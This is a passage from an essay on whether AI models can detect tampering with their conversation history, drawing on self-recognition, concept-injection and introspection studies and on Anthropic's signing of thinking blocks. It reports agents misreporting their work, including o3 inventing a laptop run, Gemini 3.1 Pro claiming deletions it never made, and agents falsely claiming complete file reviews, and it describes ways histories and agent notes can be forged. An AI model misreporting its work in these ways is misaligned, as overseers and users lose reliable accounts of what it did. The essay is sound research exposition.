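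Success can be evidence of authorship. If one model solves more problems than the others, a successful attempt is more likely than a failed one to be its work. But anyone with a list of the models' success rates could make the same inference without recognising any of the code.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake. It disowned nearly every coding session, including most of the successful ones it had produced itself, so its results on other models' sessions alone would overstate its ability to detect insertions. Its balanced accuracy rose from 54 to 86 percent when the question listed signs of an insertion. It could evidently tell many of the sessions apart, but had not used the differences when it answered without that list.

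The experiment itself introduced some clues. When the researchers' software reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, it sometimes attached a hidden tag containing a string of code. The tags were invisible in the usual transcript viewer, but the tested models received them. Opus 4.5 cited them in some of its denials, saying in one that it "would not insert hidden tracking data" into its replies. On ordinary chats, its answers with and without the tags differed by 24 percentage points.

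Ruth could detect a forged letter in much the same way. If it carried the stamp of an office she had never visited, she would have good reason to think she did not write it, even if she could not tell its style from her own.

### Comparing models on the same conversations

Each model had produced its own long histories, so differences between the models' scores could reflect differences between the histories. For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from two public collections and made 14 versions of each, or 2,772 items. They left a chosen assistant turn unchanged in two versions and replaced it in the other twelve, usually with text from another model. Fourteen models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the chosen turn was to have come from a different source than the other assistant turns.

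The researchers scored these ratings by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen replaced turn higher than a randomly chosen original one, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. Unlike a detection rate, AUROC does not depend on a model's threshold for denying that it wrote a turn.

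| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.34 |

The scores below 0.5 mean that some older OpenAI models rated the original turns as more suspicious than the replacements. A conversation about crime near an address in Virginia suggests why. The original assistant writes short, casual messages, while the replacement turn, written by GPT-4o-mini, is a formal list of resources. Sonnet 4 noticed the change of style and rated the chance of an insertion at 85. GPT-4o-mini rated it at 10 and found the turn consistent with the others. Such a list is typical of a chatbot, so a model that judges a turn by whether it looks normal, rather than whether it fits the conversation, may find the replacement less suspicious.

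A model could score highly here without being able to recognise its own writing. In most items, the tested model had written neither the original turn nor its replacement. It only had to notice that one turn did not match the rest, which a careful human reader could also do. The source of the replacement hardly affected the results, so the models were probably reacting to mismatches in general.

The models also rarely mentioned tampering unless someone asked. The researchers gave each model the same conversations as its own history, with a final message asking it to continue helping. The fourteen models produced 38,808 continuations. For every model, fewer than 1 percent mentioned tampering, and the researchers name only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as having raised it on their own. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, a turn had been replaced with an irrelevant passage about a software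 tool. Sonnet 4 rated the chance of an insertion at 100 when asked, but did not mention the turn when it was just continuing the conversation. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier online post by Africa, Souly and two other members of the same team, had described the ability to notice such changes as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

Similarly, many participants in Murphy and colleagues' study picked out the invented childhood event only once they knew that there was one. Models may also have less reason to comment on an odd earlier message, since someone who asks for help with a task usually just wants the help.

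### Altered reasoning

A model should find its own reasoning relatively easy to recognise, because reasoning is long and full of individual choices. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B). A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The models worked on difficult science and general knowledge questions and on competition mathematics. The researchers altered half of the chains and told the models that someone might have done so.

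The models' accuracy at detecting changes to their reasoning was usually only a little above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the difference was often not statistically significant, even when the researchers deleted the second half of a chain of reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's. The models did best when the researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest. Their accuracy was at chance when they had no warning that someone might have changed the reasoning.

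Napa and colleagues also told the models that there was a change and asked them to find it. On 200 general knowledge questions, the rate at which models located the rainforest sentence ranged from 42.5 percent (GPT-OSS-120B) to 89.5 percent (Qwen3-235B). When the change was a deleted or reworded step, every model's accuracy was in the low single digits.

The most important comparison tested whether models notice changes to their own reasoning better than changes to another model's, as they should if they know their own way of thinking. On the general knowledge questions, the models did about equally well with both. No model showed a significant difference, and GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 did slightly better with other models' reasoning. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were spotting abnormal reasoning in general and that self-awareness played no role.

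That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because with 200 questions per comparison, a real difference of less than about 10 percentage points could easily fail to reach significance. The study also could not test the strongest commercial models, since their developers do not let outsiders write the models' hidden reasoning. Napa and colleagues accept that such models, or newer open ones, might do better. But for the models they tested, any advantage with their own reasoning was too small to detect.

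### Recognising authorship or unfamiliar text

These results could mean that models recognise whether they wrote something, or that they recognise text unlike what they would write. By the identical-text argument, neither involves recalling the act of writing. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, likewise describes self-recognition in language models as "amnesic" and based on statistical regularities in text. To recognise whether it wrote something, a model would therefore need a sense of its own style accurate enough to identify the text's author.

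Some evidence supports the idea that models notice when their history was altered. *From Simulation to Enaction* describes a test in which five models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model predicted the next token more confidently when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models and grew with size. It was also missing from models that had been trained to predict text but not yet trained to be assistants.

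This shows that a model's own text affects it differently, but not that the model can report the difference. The same paper finds that when a model reports whether someone supplied its words, it relies on a different internal mechanism. Results on such reports have been inconsistent. According to the review in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found that models could to some extent tell their own writing from that of others. Using different prompts, Davidson and colleagues found that models picked the answer they judged best.

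The two readings predict different answers when a model has written something untypical of it, or when another author has written something that looks typical of it. Opus 4.6 denied having written its own coding sessions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to remember a session that belonged to Claude. Each model's expectations about its own work could explain these answers, but an ability to recognise authorship could not.

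The harmless preferences are a less obvious case because, in the main results, the tested model had itself written the supplied text, in a separate conversation where the researchers told it which option to defend. When Opus 4.5 said "not me", it was right about the present conversation, but the same model had written the text in the separate one. If it had been recognising its own writing in general, it should have claimed these passages. It seems instead to have noticed that it would not answer this question that way here.

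Results from extreme changes of style also fit the second reading. When Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite supplied text in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 detected 93 percent of the passages and Gemma 3 27B detected 33 percent, although Gemma had detected almost nothing in the main experiment. DeepSeek V3 disowned none of more than 2,000 pirate passages. These figures need some caution because the dialect may prompt a model to role-play.

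Still, a model's judgment that a text is "unlike what I would write" can depend on that model's own style. Opus 4.5 detected more insertions after another model had reworded them, so it must have had some information about its own style. The best explanation of the evidence is that some models have a rough sense of how they usually write and a more general ability to notice odd text, and infer authorship from both.

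This kind of inference is least reliable when a model has acted out of character. If Ruth's chatbot really had made the improbable offer of an extra month's rent, it might sincerely deny it. A model that normally behaves well might likewise sincerely deny serious misconduct that it had committed.

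## Whether a model keeps a trace of what it meant to say

A model that infers authorship from style will tend to attribute its own uncharacteristic output to someone else. It might do better if it could check what it had been about to say. A model can still use the activations from which it predicted each earlier word. If they predicted "time" and the actual word is "bread", the mismatch is evidence that someone else wrote "bread".

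A model could judge whether it meant to say a supplied word in two ways. It could use the preceding text to recompute what it would have said, or it could compare the word with activations it computed before the word appeared. Both methods will usually give the same answer because they depend on the same weights and text. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the earlier activations without changing the text.

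### A word put in the model's mouth

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models keep a trace of what they meant to say in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He asked Claude models what word came to mind when they read a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." He then filled in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked in the next user message whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

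Lindsey then ran the same conversation with altered activations. To find a pattern that represented bread, he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about 100 other words. He added this pattern to the activations for the sentence about the clock, which came before the supplied reply. The model now claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread". It also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, much as people in choice-blindness experiments explain choices they did not make. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 started to give such a reason, then backed away because it was so odd.

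The experiment used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and another Claude model judged whether each reply disowned the word. Injecting the concept of a different random word did not have the same effect, so the result depended on a match between the concept and the supplied word. Injecting the matching concept too late, during the user's question about whether the word was an accident, did not work either. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to test whether the injection had overwritten what it read.

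Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the other Claude models showed some. The evidence about those other models is weak because Lindsey compared models by each one's largest drop in apologies across several injection strengths and many layers (the successive stages of a model's computation). With 50 trials, two rates can easily differ by ten percentage points by chance, so at least one of the many settings would probably show a drop even if the injection did nothing. The result for Opus 4.1 is stronger because apologies fell across a range of middle layers.

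The experiment shows that the model's verdict depends on earlier activations as well as on the text, but it is less clear that those activations record an intention. If the model works out afresh what word the clock sentence brings to mind, and starts from activations for that sentence that now include a representation of bread, it may arrive at "bread" without using any earlier plan. Lindsey allows for this when he describes a spectrum between recalculating from the raw text and looking up a finished prediction. He thinks the most likely mechanism compares the word with the model's earlier predictions, but he does not claim to have found it.

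The question is also about whether the model meant to say the word, which is different from whether the model produced it. If Ruth tells a friend that she posted her letter on Thursday when she meant Tuesday, she can truthfully say that "Thursday" was an accident, even though she said it. A model that apologises for "bread" likewise treats the word as its own slip. It correctly denies that it meant to say the word, but it has not detected that someone else supplied it.

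### How predictable a model finds its own text

A model's expectations also affect how it continues a text. *From Simulation to Enaction*, by Asvin G. and Lindsey, measures this with *entropy*, which here means the model's uncertainty about the next token. If p is the probability of each possible token, then

H = −Σ p × log p

Entropy is zero when the model is certain what comes next. If Ruth's chatbot is equally likely to write "post" or "email", the entropy is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If it would write "post" 98 percent of the time, the entropy is about 0.10.

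As described earlier, models are more certain when reading their own answers. For models with about 70 billion weights, the difference in entropy was between 0.1 and 0.4. The effect remained when Asvin G. and Lindsey told all the models to write like pirates, so it does not depend only on the usual tone of a chatbot.

Asvin G. and Lindsey examined an open model, OLMo-3 32B, after each stage of its training to see when the effect appears. It first appeared once the model had learned to imitate example conversations, but only if the text had the assistant label. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended the effect to text with the user label or no label, and a final stage of practice on problems with checkable answers widened the gap. The effect's early appearance is surprising because the first two of these stages do not require a model to practise on its own output.

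None of this requires a model to recall writing anything. The *surprise* of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Asvin G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a text and found that the entropy H of the model's next prediction changed roughly as follows, where S is the surprise of the added token:

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

When a token is more surprising than the model expected, the model becomes less certain about what follows. The size of this effect, a, was similar with and without the chat format, and even in a model with no assistant training. The change in uncertainty after a token exactly as surprising as expected, β, was near zero outside the chat format but strongly negative within it, so in a chat the model grows more certain after such a token. On average, a model's own text surprises it as much as it expects, while another author's text tends to surprise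 it more. So low entropy cannot distinguish the model's own text from a second copy's.

### Swapping the stored activations

Entropy is a side effect that a model does not have to report. Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked for explicit reports from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B. They used eight pairs of requests on subjects such as food, sport and philosophers. In each pair, one request left the choice open, as in "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other named a topic, such as haggis.

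With the open requests, the model had often more or less settled on a topic before it wrote anything. Over 50 attempts at each request, it chose the same topic much more often than the version without assistant training did. If the researchers supplied an opening about a different topic, its entropy was higher for the rest of the answer. (One sentence in the paper gives this result the wrong way round, but the abstract and the graph agree on it.)

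Asvin G. and Lindsey then told Llama there was a 50 percent chance that someone else had written the opening of its reply. Llama had to answer the request and end by judging whether this had happened. They replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from the other request in the pair, but left the visible text and the stored activations for the answer unchanged.

In one test, Llama chose a food freely, say pizza, and correctly said that the opening was its own. When the researchers replaced its stored activations for that request with those from the request about haggis, it falsely said that somebody had supplied the opening. The swap could produce this error in all eight subject areas for at least one choice of when to make it, and in five when made from the first token of the answer.

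The opposite test began with a supplied opening about haggis, which Llama normally flagged, and swapped in activations from the request about haggis. The researchers ran this test in the five areas where Llama reliably detected short supplied openings. Before the swap, Llama assigned a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99 to the verdict that someone had supplied the text. After the swap, this probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

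Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores an intention in its activations for the request and compares the answer with it. But they replaced everything the model had stored about the request, so after the swap it may have processed the conversation as though the user had asked about haggis. An answer about pizza would then look as if it had been supplied because it did not fit the question. The case for a stored intention would be much stronger if Llama, when asked, could still repeat the user's original words after the swap, as in Lindsey's copying test with Claude.

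The swap also suggests that explicit reports and the entropy effect use different mechanisms. A model's entropy changes as it reads, whereas Llama's verdict changed even when the researchers made the swap after the answer was complete, just before Llama began to assess it. The comparison therefore seems to happen only when the model has to give a verdict.

A second test supports the same conclusion. The researchers had already found directions in Llama's activations that tracked surprise and entropy, and pushing the activations along the surprise directions changed the model's entropy. They split the effect of the swap into a part that lay along all these directions and a part that did not. The part along the directions did not change the verdict when applied alone, while the other part reproduced the whole change. Llama's reports therefore do not seem to use the measure of surprise that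 affects its entropy, though the two mechanisms might still share something the researchers did not look for.

This could explain two earlier findings that *From Simulation to Enaction* reviews. Wataoka and colleagues found that models acting as judges prefer their own text largely because it is predictable to them. But Ackerman and Panickssery found that predictability did not reliably indicate which texts a smaller Llama model would claim to have written. They identified a separate "self" direction in the model's activations, and by shifting the activations either way along it, they could make the model claim or deny having written a text.

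### Intention as evidence of authorship

If a model can compare a word with what it was about to say, its answer about whether it meant that word is evidence about its intention. It is more likely to say "I didn't mean that" if its earlier activations favored a different word. But even a perfectly accurate report of intention would not prove whether the model wrote the word.

The activations before a word are the same whether the software then picks the word or someone supplies it. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude never had a chance to answer, so its "intention" was only the prediction it computed while reading up to the supplied word. A model may therefore accept a supplied word that it was about to say and disown an improbable word that it produced, as it may when it judges by probability.

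Whether a model keeps the trace is also debatable. If the provider stores the activations, a state computed before the word survives and helps to produce the model's verdict on what it meant to say, much as Martin and Deutscher's theory of memory requires. Otherwise, the model recomputes the activations from the text. The verdict will be essentially the same either way, so the model cannot distinguish a surviving trace from a reconstruction.

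Like the implanter in Ruth's case, Lindsey's injection changes what the model reports having meant without changing anything that happened. The model's explanation of the false intention can sound as reasonable as that of a true one. A model needs some assurance that nobody has altered its activations before it can rely on them, and it cannot get this assurance by consulting the same activations again.

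An ordinary user cannot reach a model's activations directly, but can change them by editing the text that determines them. Before adding the offer of an extra month's rent to the chatbot's words, Ruth's landlord could insert an earlier message in which Ruth says that she would like to be generous. The chatbot would then compute activations that already made an offer likely, and the forged sentence would look like something it had meant to write.

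### Direct access or inference

Most of the published criticism concerns a related experiment on injected concepts. Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. At the best strength and layer, Opus 4.1 correctly reported and named the concept on about 20 percent of trials. None of the standard Claude models claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

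Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, repeated this experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models reported many of the injections and made no false reports when nothing was injected. The reports could come from direct access to the altered activations or from inference. An injection changes what text a model predicts, so ordinary text may look strange to it, and it might infer that something has happened to it. Similarly, Ruth could infer that she has a fever because a warm room feels cold, without noticing that she feels ill.

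To separate the two, Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into a model, showed it a conversation between a researcher and a second, fictional model, and asked it whether the second model had received an injected thought. The conversation contained almost no evidence either way, since the second model had only said "Ok." If the first model was inferring an injection from the strangeness of the text, it should have said yes about the second model as often as about itself.

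The models often answered "yes" about the other model, which suggests that they were partly relying on inference. But in some layers they answered "yes" more often about themselves, by up to 51 percentage points in Qwen and 15 in Llama. Lederman and Mahowald at first took this gap as evidence of direct access.

They later lost confidence in that conclusion, as they explain in an appendix to the revised paper. The question about the other model had used a much longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself with a similarly long prompt, it also reported few injections in the early layers, where the gap had been largest. When they asked about another model with a short prompt, Qwen answered yes much more often than it had with the long one, though in many cases still less often than about itself. Some evidence for direct access remains, but it depends heavily on how they worded the question.

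In another test, they replaced the model's "Ok" with the name of a concept, such as "Blood", which made no sense in the conversation. When they had injected nothing, neither model ever reported an injected thought in itself. But when the fictional model gave the same odd reply, Qwen concluded on 58 percent of trials that the fictional model had received an injected thought, and Llama did so on 29 percent. These models seem to have been more ready to explain a strange word from another speaker than one that appeared to be their own.

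Lederman and Mahowald also found that the models often detected that something was unusual without identifying it. About 75 percent of the wrong concepts Qwen named were "apple". Correct names tended to come later in a reply than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, the model still reported injections about as often but named the right concept much less often. The injection may therefore have led the model to the right name by making it more likely to write about the concept.

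A general alarm of this kind cannot explain Lindsey's result with supplied words. The model accepted "bread" after Lindsey injected the concept of bread, but an unrelated injection did not have the same effect, so something in the model must have been sensitive to which concept was injected. Inference could still explain the result, because injecting bread makes the word "bread" less surprising, and the model may accept it for that reason alone.

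Other researchers have also found evidence of introspection in open models, with similar limits. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel and three colleagues injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation and stopped injecting them before asking about them, so only the stored activations could carry the effect. After reading a document on how a model might gain access to such activations, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reported 39.9 percent of the injections, with a false positive rate of 0.8 percent. A report was therefore about 50 times as likely after an injection as without one, which makes it strong evidence of an injection. Without a helpful document, the effect was negligible. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) finds that models' reports about their internal states depend on those states, but that the ability is narrow and sensitive to the prompt.

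*Introspection or entropy?*, an online post about another replication in open models, is more sceptical. It accepts that models' reports can be accurate and can depend on the internal states they describe. But it also requires that a report come from inside the model, without relying on the model's own output, and that the model represent the fact that it is in that state. The post concludes that current open models meet neither condition. It tests whether injections also make models more likely to say yes to unrelated factual questions. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this for most such questions. However, when they asked Qwen whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it said yes in up to 16 percent of trials with an injection and never without one.

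All of these open models are well behind the current frontier, as Asvin G. and Lindsey acknowledge about the ones they used, and Lindsey tested his Claude models before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. His strongest models gave the clearest results, so newer models may be better at this. Even if they are, they may not be better at long tasks in which their own words alternate with documents and software output, which none of these experiments tested.

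Researchers could also adapt Lederman and Mahowald's comparison to test how models judge supplied words. They could inject the concept of bread into a model, show it another chatbot that answers "bread", and ask whether that chatbot meant to say it. If the model were as likely to say yes about the other chatbot as about itself, it would probably be judging how natural the word seemed rather than consulting its own intention.

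Even a difference between the two cases might not show that the model knows its intentions better than anyone else could. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), by Lederman, Mahowald and two colleagues, counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process that uses no more computation and is available to an outsider without special knowledge. Anyone with a copy of the model and the conversation can run the text up to the supplied word and read off the probability that the model gave it. This method is more exact than asking the model whether it meant to say the word, and an injection into the original model's activations would not affect the copy.

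## What the history leaves out, and how others can vouch for it

A conversation history can mislead a model even if nobody has tampered with it, because it may not contain everything the model did. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot to think of a number between 1 and 100 and keep it secret. The chatbot picks 62 in its hidden reasoning and replies, "Done." If the software removes that reasoning before the next turn, the chatbot no longer has access to the number. When Ruth asks whether the number is above 50, the chatbot can only choose again, and nothing in the conversation history shows that this is a new choice.

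### Missing reasoning, summaries and notes

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not see most of its reasoning from earlier turns, according to Anthropic's 2025 documentation for the model. Newer models usually can. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, Opus models from 4.5 onwards and Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default. Haiku models up to 4.5 keep only the reasoning from the current turn.

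Changing models can also remove reasoning. On Anthropic's own service, a conversation keeps its earlier reasoning when it moves from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1, but loses it when it moves the other way.

Even when a model keeps its reasoning, the user sees something different. Developers can show users a summary of the reasoning, but a second model writes that summary, and the first model never receives it. If the summary calls Ruth's case "borderline" and she asks the chatbot what it meant, the word may not appear anywhere in the chatbot's record.

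Long sessions lose much more of the history, because many applications eventually replace the conversation with a summary, a step developers call *compaction*. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, another guide for developers, recommends a simple form in which the next request contains only the summary and the new instruction. In its example, both are in a message labeled as the user's. The model then has no assistant turns to consult, and its only record of what it did is a text that appears to come from someone else.

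Suppose Ruth's chatbot wrote three drafts of her letter, and the summary reads "Drafted a letter about the broken boiler; user prefers the short version." If Ruth asks whether the first draft threatened to withhold rent, the chatbot can estimate how likely it was to write that, but the summary does not show whether it did.

Developers can specify what a summary must keep, as in Anthropic's example, "preserve every ticker, position size, and stated assumption". This works only if someone knows in advance which details will matter. Anthropic reports that simple compaction performs about as well as more elaborate methods for most work. But a summary that is good enough for finishing a letter can still omit what the earlier drafts contained.

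Software can also delete the results of a model's old tool calls (its requests to outside programs). The history may then show that the chatbot opened Ruth's lease, but not what the lease said. If she asks whether the chatbot had seen the repairs clause when it advised her, it cannot tell.

An *agent*, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, may also rely on notes from earlier sessions. Suppose a note reads "Checked the lease, no problems." If Ruth asks whether the agent read the annex, the note does not help, because the agent could have written the same words without opening the annex. Anyone who can write to an agent's notes can also plant false entries.

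### Reports of work the agent did not do

Notes and summaries are only as reliable as the agent's account of its work, and researchers have found many false accounts. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code although it had no tool for doing so. When users challenged the claim, the model often defended it, in one case by saying it had used a laptop outside the chat. Transluce suggested that part of the cause might be missing reasoning: a model that no longer has the reasoning behind an answer may invent a story when someone asks how it reached the answer.

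OpenAI's documentation describes o3 as able to run Python code while reasoning, and marks the model as no longer in production. But newer agents also misreport their work. In one test described in *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up an email account. It used up its quota of queries without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a Spotify account but abandoned the removals the user had also asked for. It then marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions.

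These tests put agents under pressure, and others make the task impossible. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), for example, disables the tools an agent needs to read a file. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, instead gave twelve models tasks they could complete. The agents reviewed collections of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. Every collection was small enough to fit in the model's context window, and the agents had instructions to report how they had scoped the review.

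Smyth and colleagues checked the reports against transcripts of the tool calls. They counted a file as seen if the agent had received even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68 percent). In 622 of those runs (80 percent), the report was misleading. The agent claimed a complete review in 409 runs and did not mention the gap in the other 213. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had seen every file.

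These figures limit how much an agent's claim is worth as evidence. Smyth and colleagues do not report how many agents that saw every file also claimed a complete review. But even if all of them did, the share of such claims that were true can be no higher than this:

| Model | Saw every file | Falsely claimed a complete review | Highest possible share of true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 of 100 runs | 48 | 34% |
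| Claude Opus 5 | 39 of 100 runs | 36 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 of 100 runs | 34 | 55% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 of 100 runs | 8 | 69% |
| All twelve models | 366 of 1,140 runs | 409 | 47% |

Across all models, agents claimed to have reviewed everything in 53 percent of incomplete runs, so the likelihood ratio of that claim is at most 1.9. Grok-4.6's claims look more credible mainly because it made few of them. In 54 of its 100 runs, it missed files and did not mention the gap.

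Missing records do not explain most of this. An agent that worked alone had its tool calls in its context, so before writing the report it could have checked which files it had opened. A complete record may not prevent false reports in other settings either. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) gave an agent the true log of its actions before it reported, and the rate of one class of false reports fell only from 80 to 71 percent.

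An agent that delegates can check less of what was done. In 61 of its 100 runs, Sonnet 5 passed parts of the task to other agents, called subagents. The main agent may have only the subagent's word that the subagent read a file. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

Users describe the same problem outside the laboratory. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, 10.3 percent of the reports involved an agent misrepresenting its actions. In one case, an agent said it had updated a file, one of 15, but the user found that it had defined a function there that nothing called. The 10.3 percent is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often agents misreport ordinary work. The 68 and 80 percent come from five kinds of file review and may not apply to other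 tasks.

None of these studies measured errors in the notes that agents leave for later sessions. But an agent that falsely tells a user it reviewed every file could easily write the same claim in its notes. The next session would then start with a false account of the work, even though nobody had altered the record.

### How a digital signature works

A model's history can therefore be false because someone changed it or because it was false when the model wrote it. A digital signature protects only against the first. Suppose a provider signs every reply that its chatbot writes to Ruth. It would work roughly like this:

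1. The provider creates two linked keys, which are very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. When the chatbot finishes a draft, the provider's software calculates a short fingerprint of the text. Changing even a comma would produce a different fingerprint.
3. The software uses the private key and the fingerprint to calculate a signature, which it sends along with the draft.
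4. Later, anyone with the draft and the signature can calculate the fingerprint again and use the public key to test whether the signature matches.

If Ruth's landlord adds an offer of extra rent to the draft, the old signature no longer matches, and he cannot make a new one without the private key. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly this text, unless the method has been broken. If it fails, the text, signature and key do not belong together, but the check does not show who caused the mismatch or why. The text may be intact and the signature damaged.

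What a valid signature proves about authorship depends on what the provider signs. If it signs the whole history, including assistant turns that a developer supplied, the signature shows that nobody has changed those turns since, but not that the model wrote them. If it signs each reply separately, the landlord can copy a genuine reply into a different conversation, where its signature will still be valid. To prevent this, the signature must also cover the text around the reply.

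### The signature on Claude's reasoning

Anthropic attaches a signature to each *thinking block*, the part of a response that holds Claude's reasoning. Unlike a textbook signature, it also contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. When a developer returns the block with the next request, Anthropic's server decrypts the reasoning and gives it to the model. According to *Thinking encryption*, AWS's documentation for its version of the service, the signature is also used to verify that Claude generated the block.

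McCanna points out in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that Anthropic holds the key and the user's machine never receives it. Ruth could check a block herself with a published key, but here she has to send it to Anthropic and see whether the service accepts it.

Originally, a valid signature showed that Claude had generated the reasoning, but not that the rest of the conversation was unchanged. In 2026, Anthropic began requiring each reasoning block to be returned with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and preceding messages. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the rule applies by default to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. According to Anthropic's release notes, it has applied to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 since they launched on 9 November.

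Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help article with the same title as the developers' guide, gives *distillation*, the use of one model's output to train another, as the reason for the check. A user could edit the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, and Anthropic wants to stop people from doing this on an industrial scale. The developers' guide adds that the check prevents people from reusing reasoning under different, possibly hostile instructions.

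Suppose the landlord edits the chatbot's first draft after the chatbot has reasoned about a second one. The thinking block that holds the later reasoning no longer matches the messages before it, so by default the service returns an error. The developer can instead have the service remove that block and every thinking block after it. The chatbot then replies to the altered conversation without that reasoning. The service can list the removed blocks for the developer.

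The landlord has other ways to change the history without failing the check. It covers only what comes before a thinking block, so it won't catch an edit to the latest draft if no block follows. He can also leave all the thinking blocks out of the request, unless a tool call is unfinished. Developers can still write assistant turns of their own. The check is meant to protect Claude's reasoning from misuse, not to give Claude a reliable record of its past, so these gaps are not really faults.

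Failed checks often have innocent causes. A check can fail because an application puts the current time into the system prompt, which changes the prompt with every request, or because a linked image has changed since the model last saw it. *Elevated errors* (2026), Anthropic's report on a fault in January, describes "invalid signature" errors that developers received when they moved conversations between Anthropic's service and the cloud platforms that also offer Claude. A failed check is evidence of an edit only if edits cause failures more often than chance faults do, and even then the edit may be routine.

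A successful check also doesn't prove that the model wrote the reasoning it receives as its own. Some Claude models can read one another's thinking blocks, so Fable 5.2 may receive reasoning that came from Opus 5.5. And the check compares the text the developer sent, not the text that reaches the model, so it succeeds even if Anthropic's own software replaces old turns with a summary.

### Histories and logs that someone else keeps

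If the provider stores the conversation, an intruder who gets into Ruth's application has no old turns to edit. Anthropic's message threads expire too soon to settle a dispute the following week, but other stored copies last longer. For example, organisations with an enterprise account can retrieve their members' chats from Anthropic and compare them with a transcript that somebody hands in. The comparison shows whether the transcript matches the stored copy, but not whether the chatbot did what it claimed to have done.

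For that, Ruth needs evidence from the tools. On 14 October 2026, Anthropic launched a test version of one source of such evidence, which lets developers send traces of model requests and agent sessions to their own monitoring system. Some traces come from the developer's software and others from Anthropic's servers. If the landlord edits the history but can't edit the monitoring system, the two records will differ. A match between them is weak evidence if he controls both, just as agreement among several memories is weak evidence if they all come from one implanter.

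Even an accurate log may not show whether an action succeeded. If it showed that the email program reported "sent", Ruth would still have to ask the landlord, or check his email provider's records, to find out whether her letter arrived. Similarly, a log would have shown that the agent edited the user's fifteenth file, but only a test of the program would have shown that the new function did nothing.

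The checks therefore establish different things:

| Check | The text is unchanged | This model produced it | The action took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on a whole conversation | yes, since the signing | only if the provider confirms who wrote each turn | no |
| Anthropic's check on a thinking block | yes, for what the developer sent before the block | only that a Claude model produced the reasoning | no |
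| History stored by the provider | yes, if the provider kept it accurately | for replies it generated, but not for supplied turns | no |
| Independent log of tool calls | only for what the log also recorded | it can link a request to a session | that the tool ran and what it returned |
| Records where the action had its effect | no | usually not | usually yes |

Ruth needs more than one record to certify that her chatbot sent the letter. An email in the landlord's inbox shows that the letter arrived, but she might have sent it herself. A log that links the email to a request from the chatbot's session would make that much less likely.

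### Why a successful check does not inform the model

Anthropic runs its check before the model processes the conversation. If the service returns an error, the model does not process the request. If the check succeeds, the model receives the same text it would have received without the check. By the identical-text argument, it then computes the same activations, so only Anthropic learns anything from the check.

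The provider could add the message "This history is verified", but the landlord could type the same sentence into a forged history. If forged histories are as likely to contain it as genuine ones, its likelihood ratio is 1. A model could instead use a tool to check with the provider whether the history is genuine. But in an ordinary application the developer's software returns the result, and whoever controls that software can change it.

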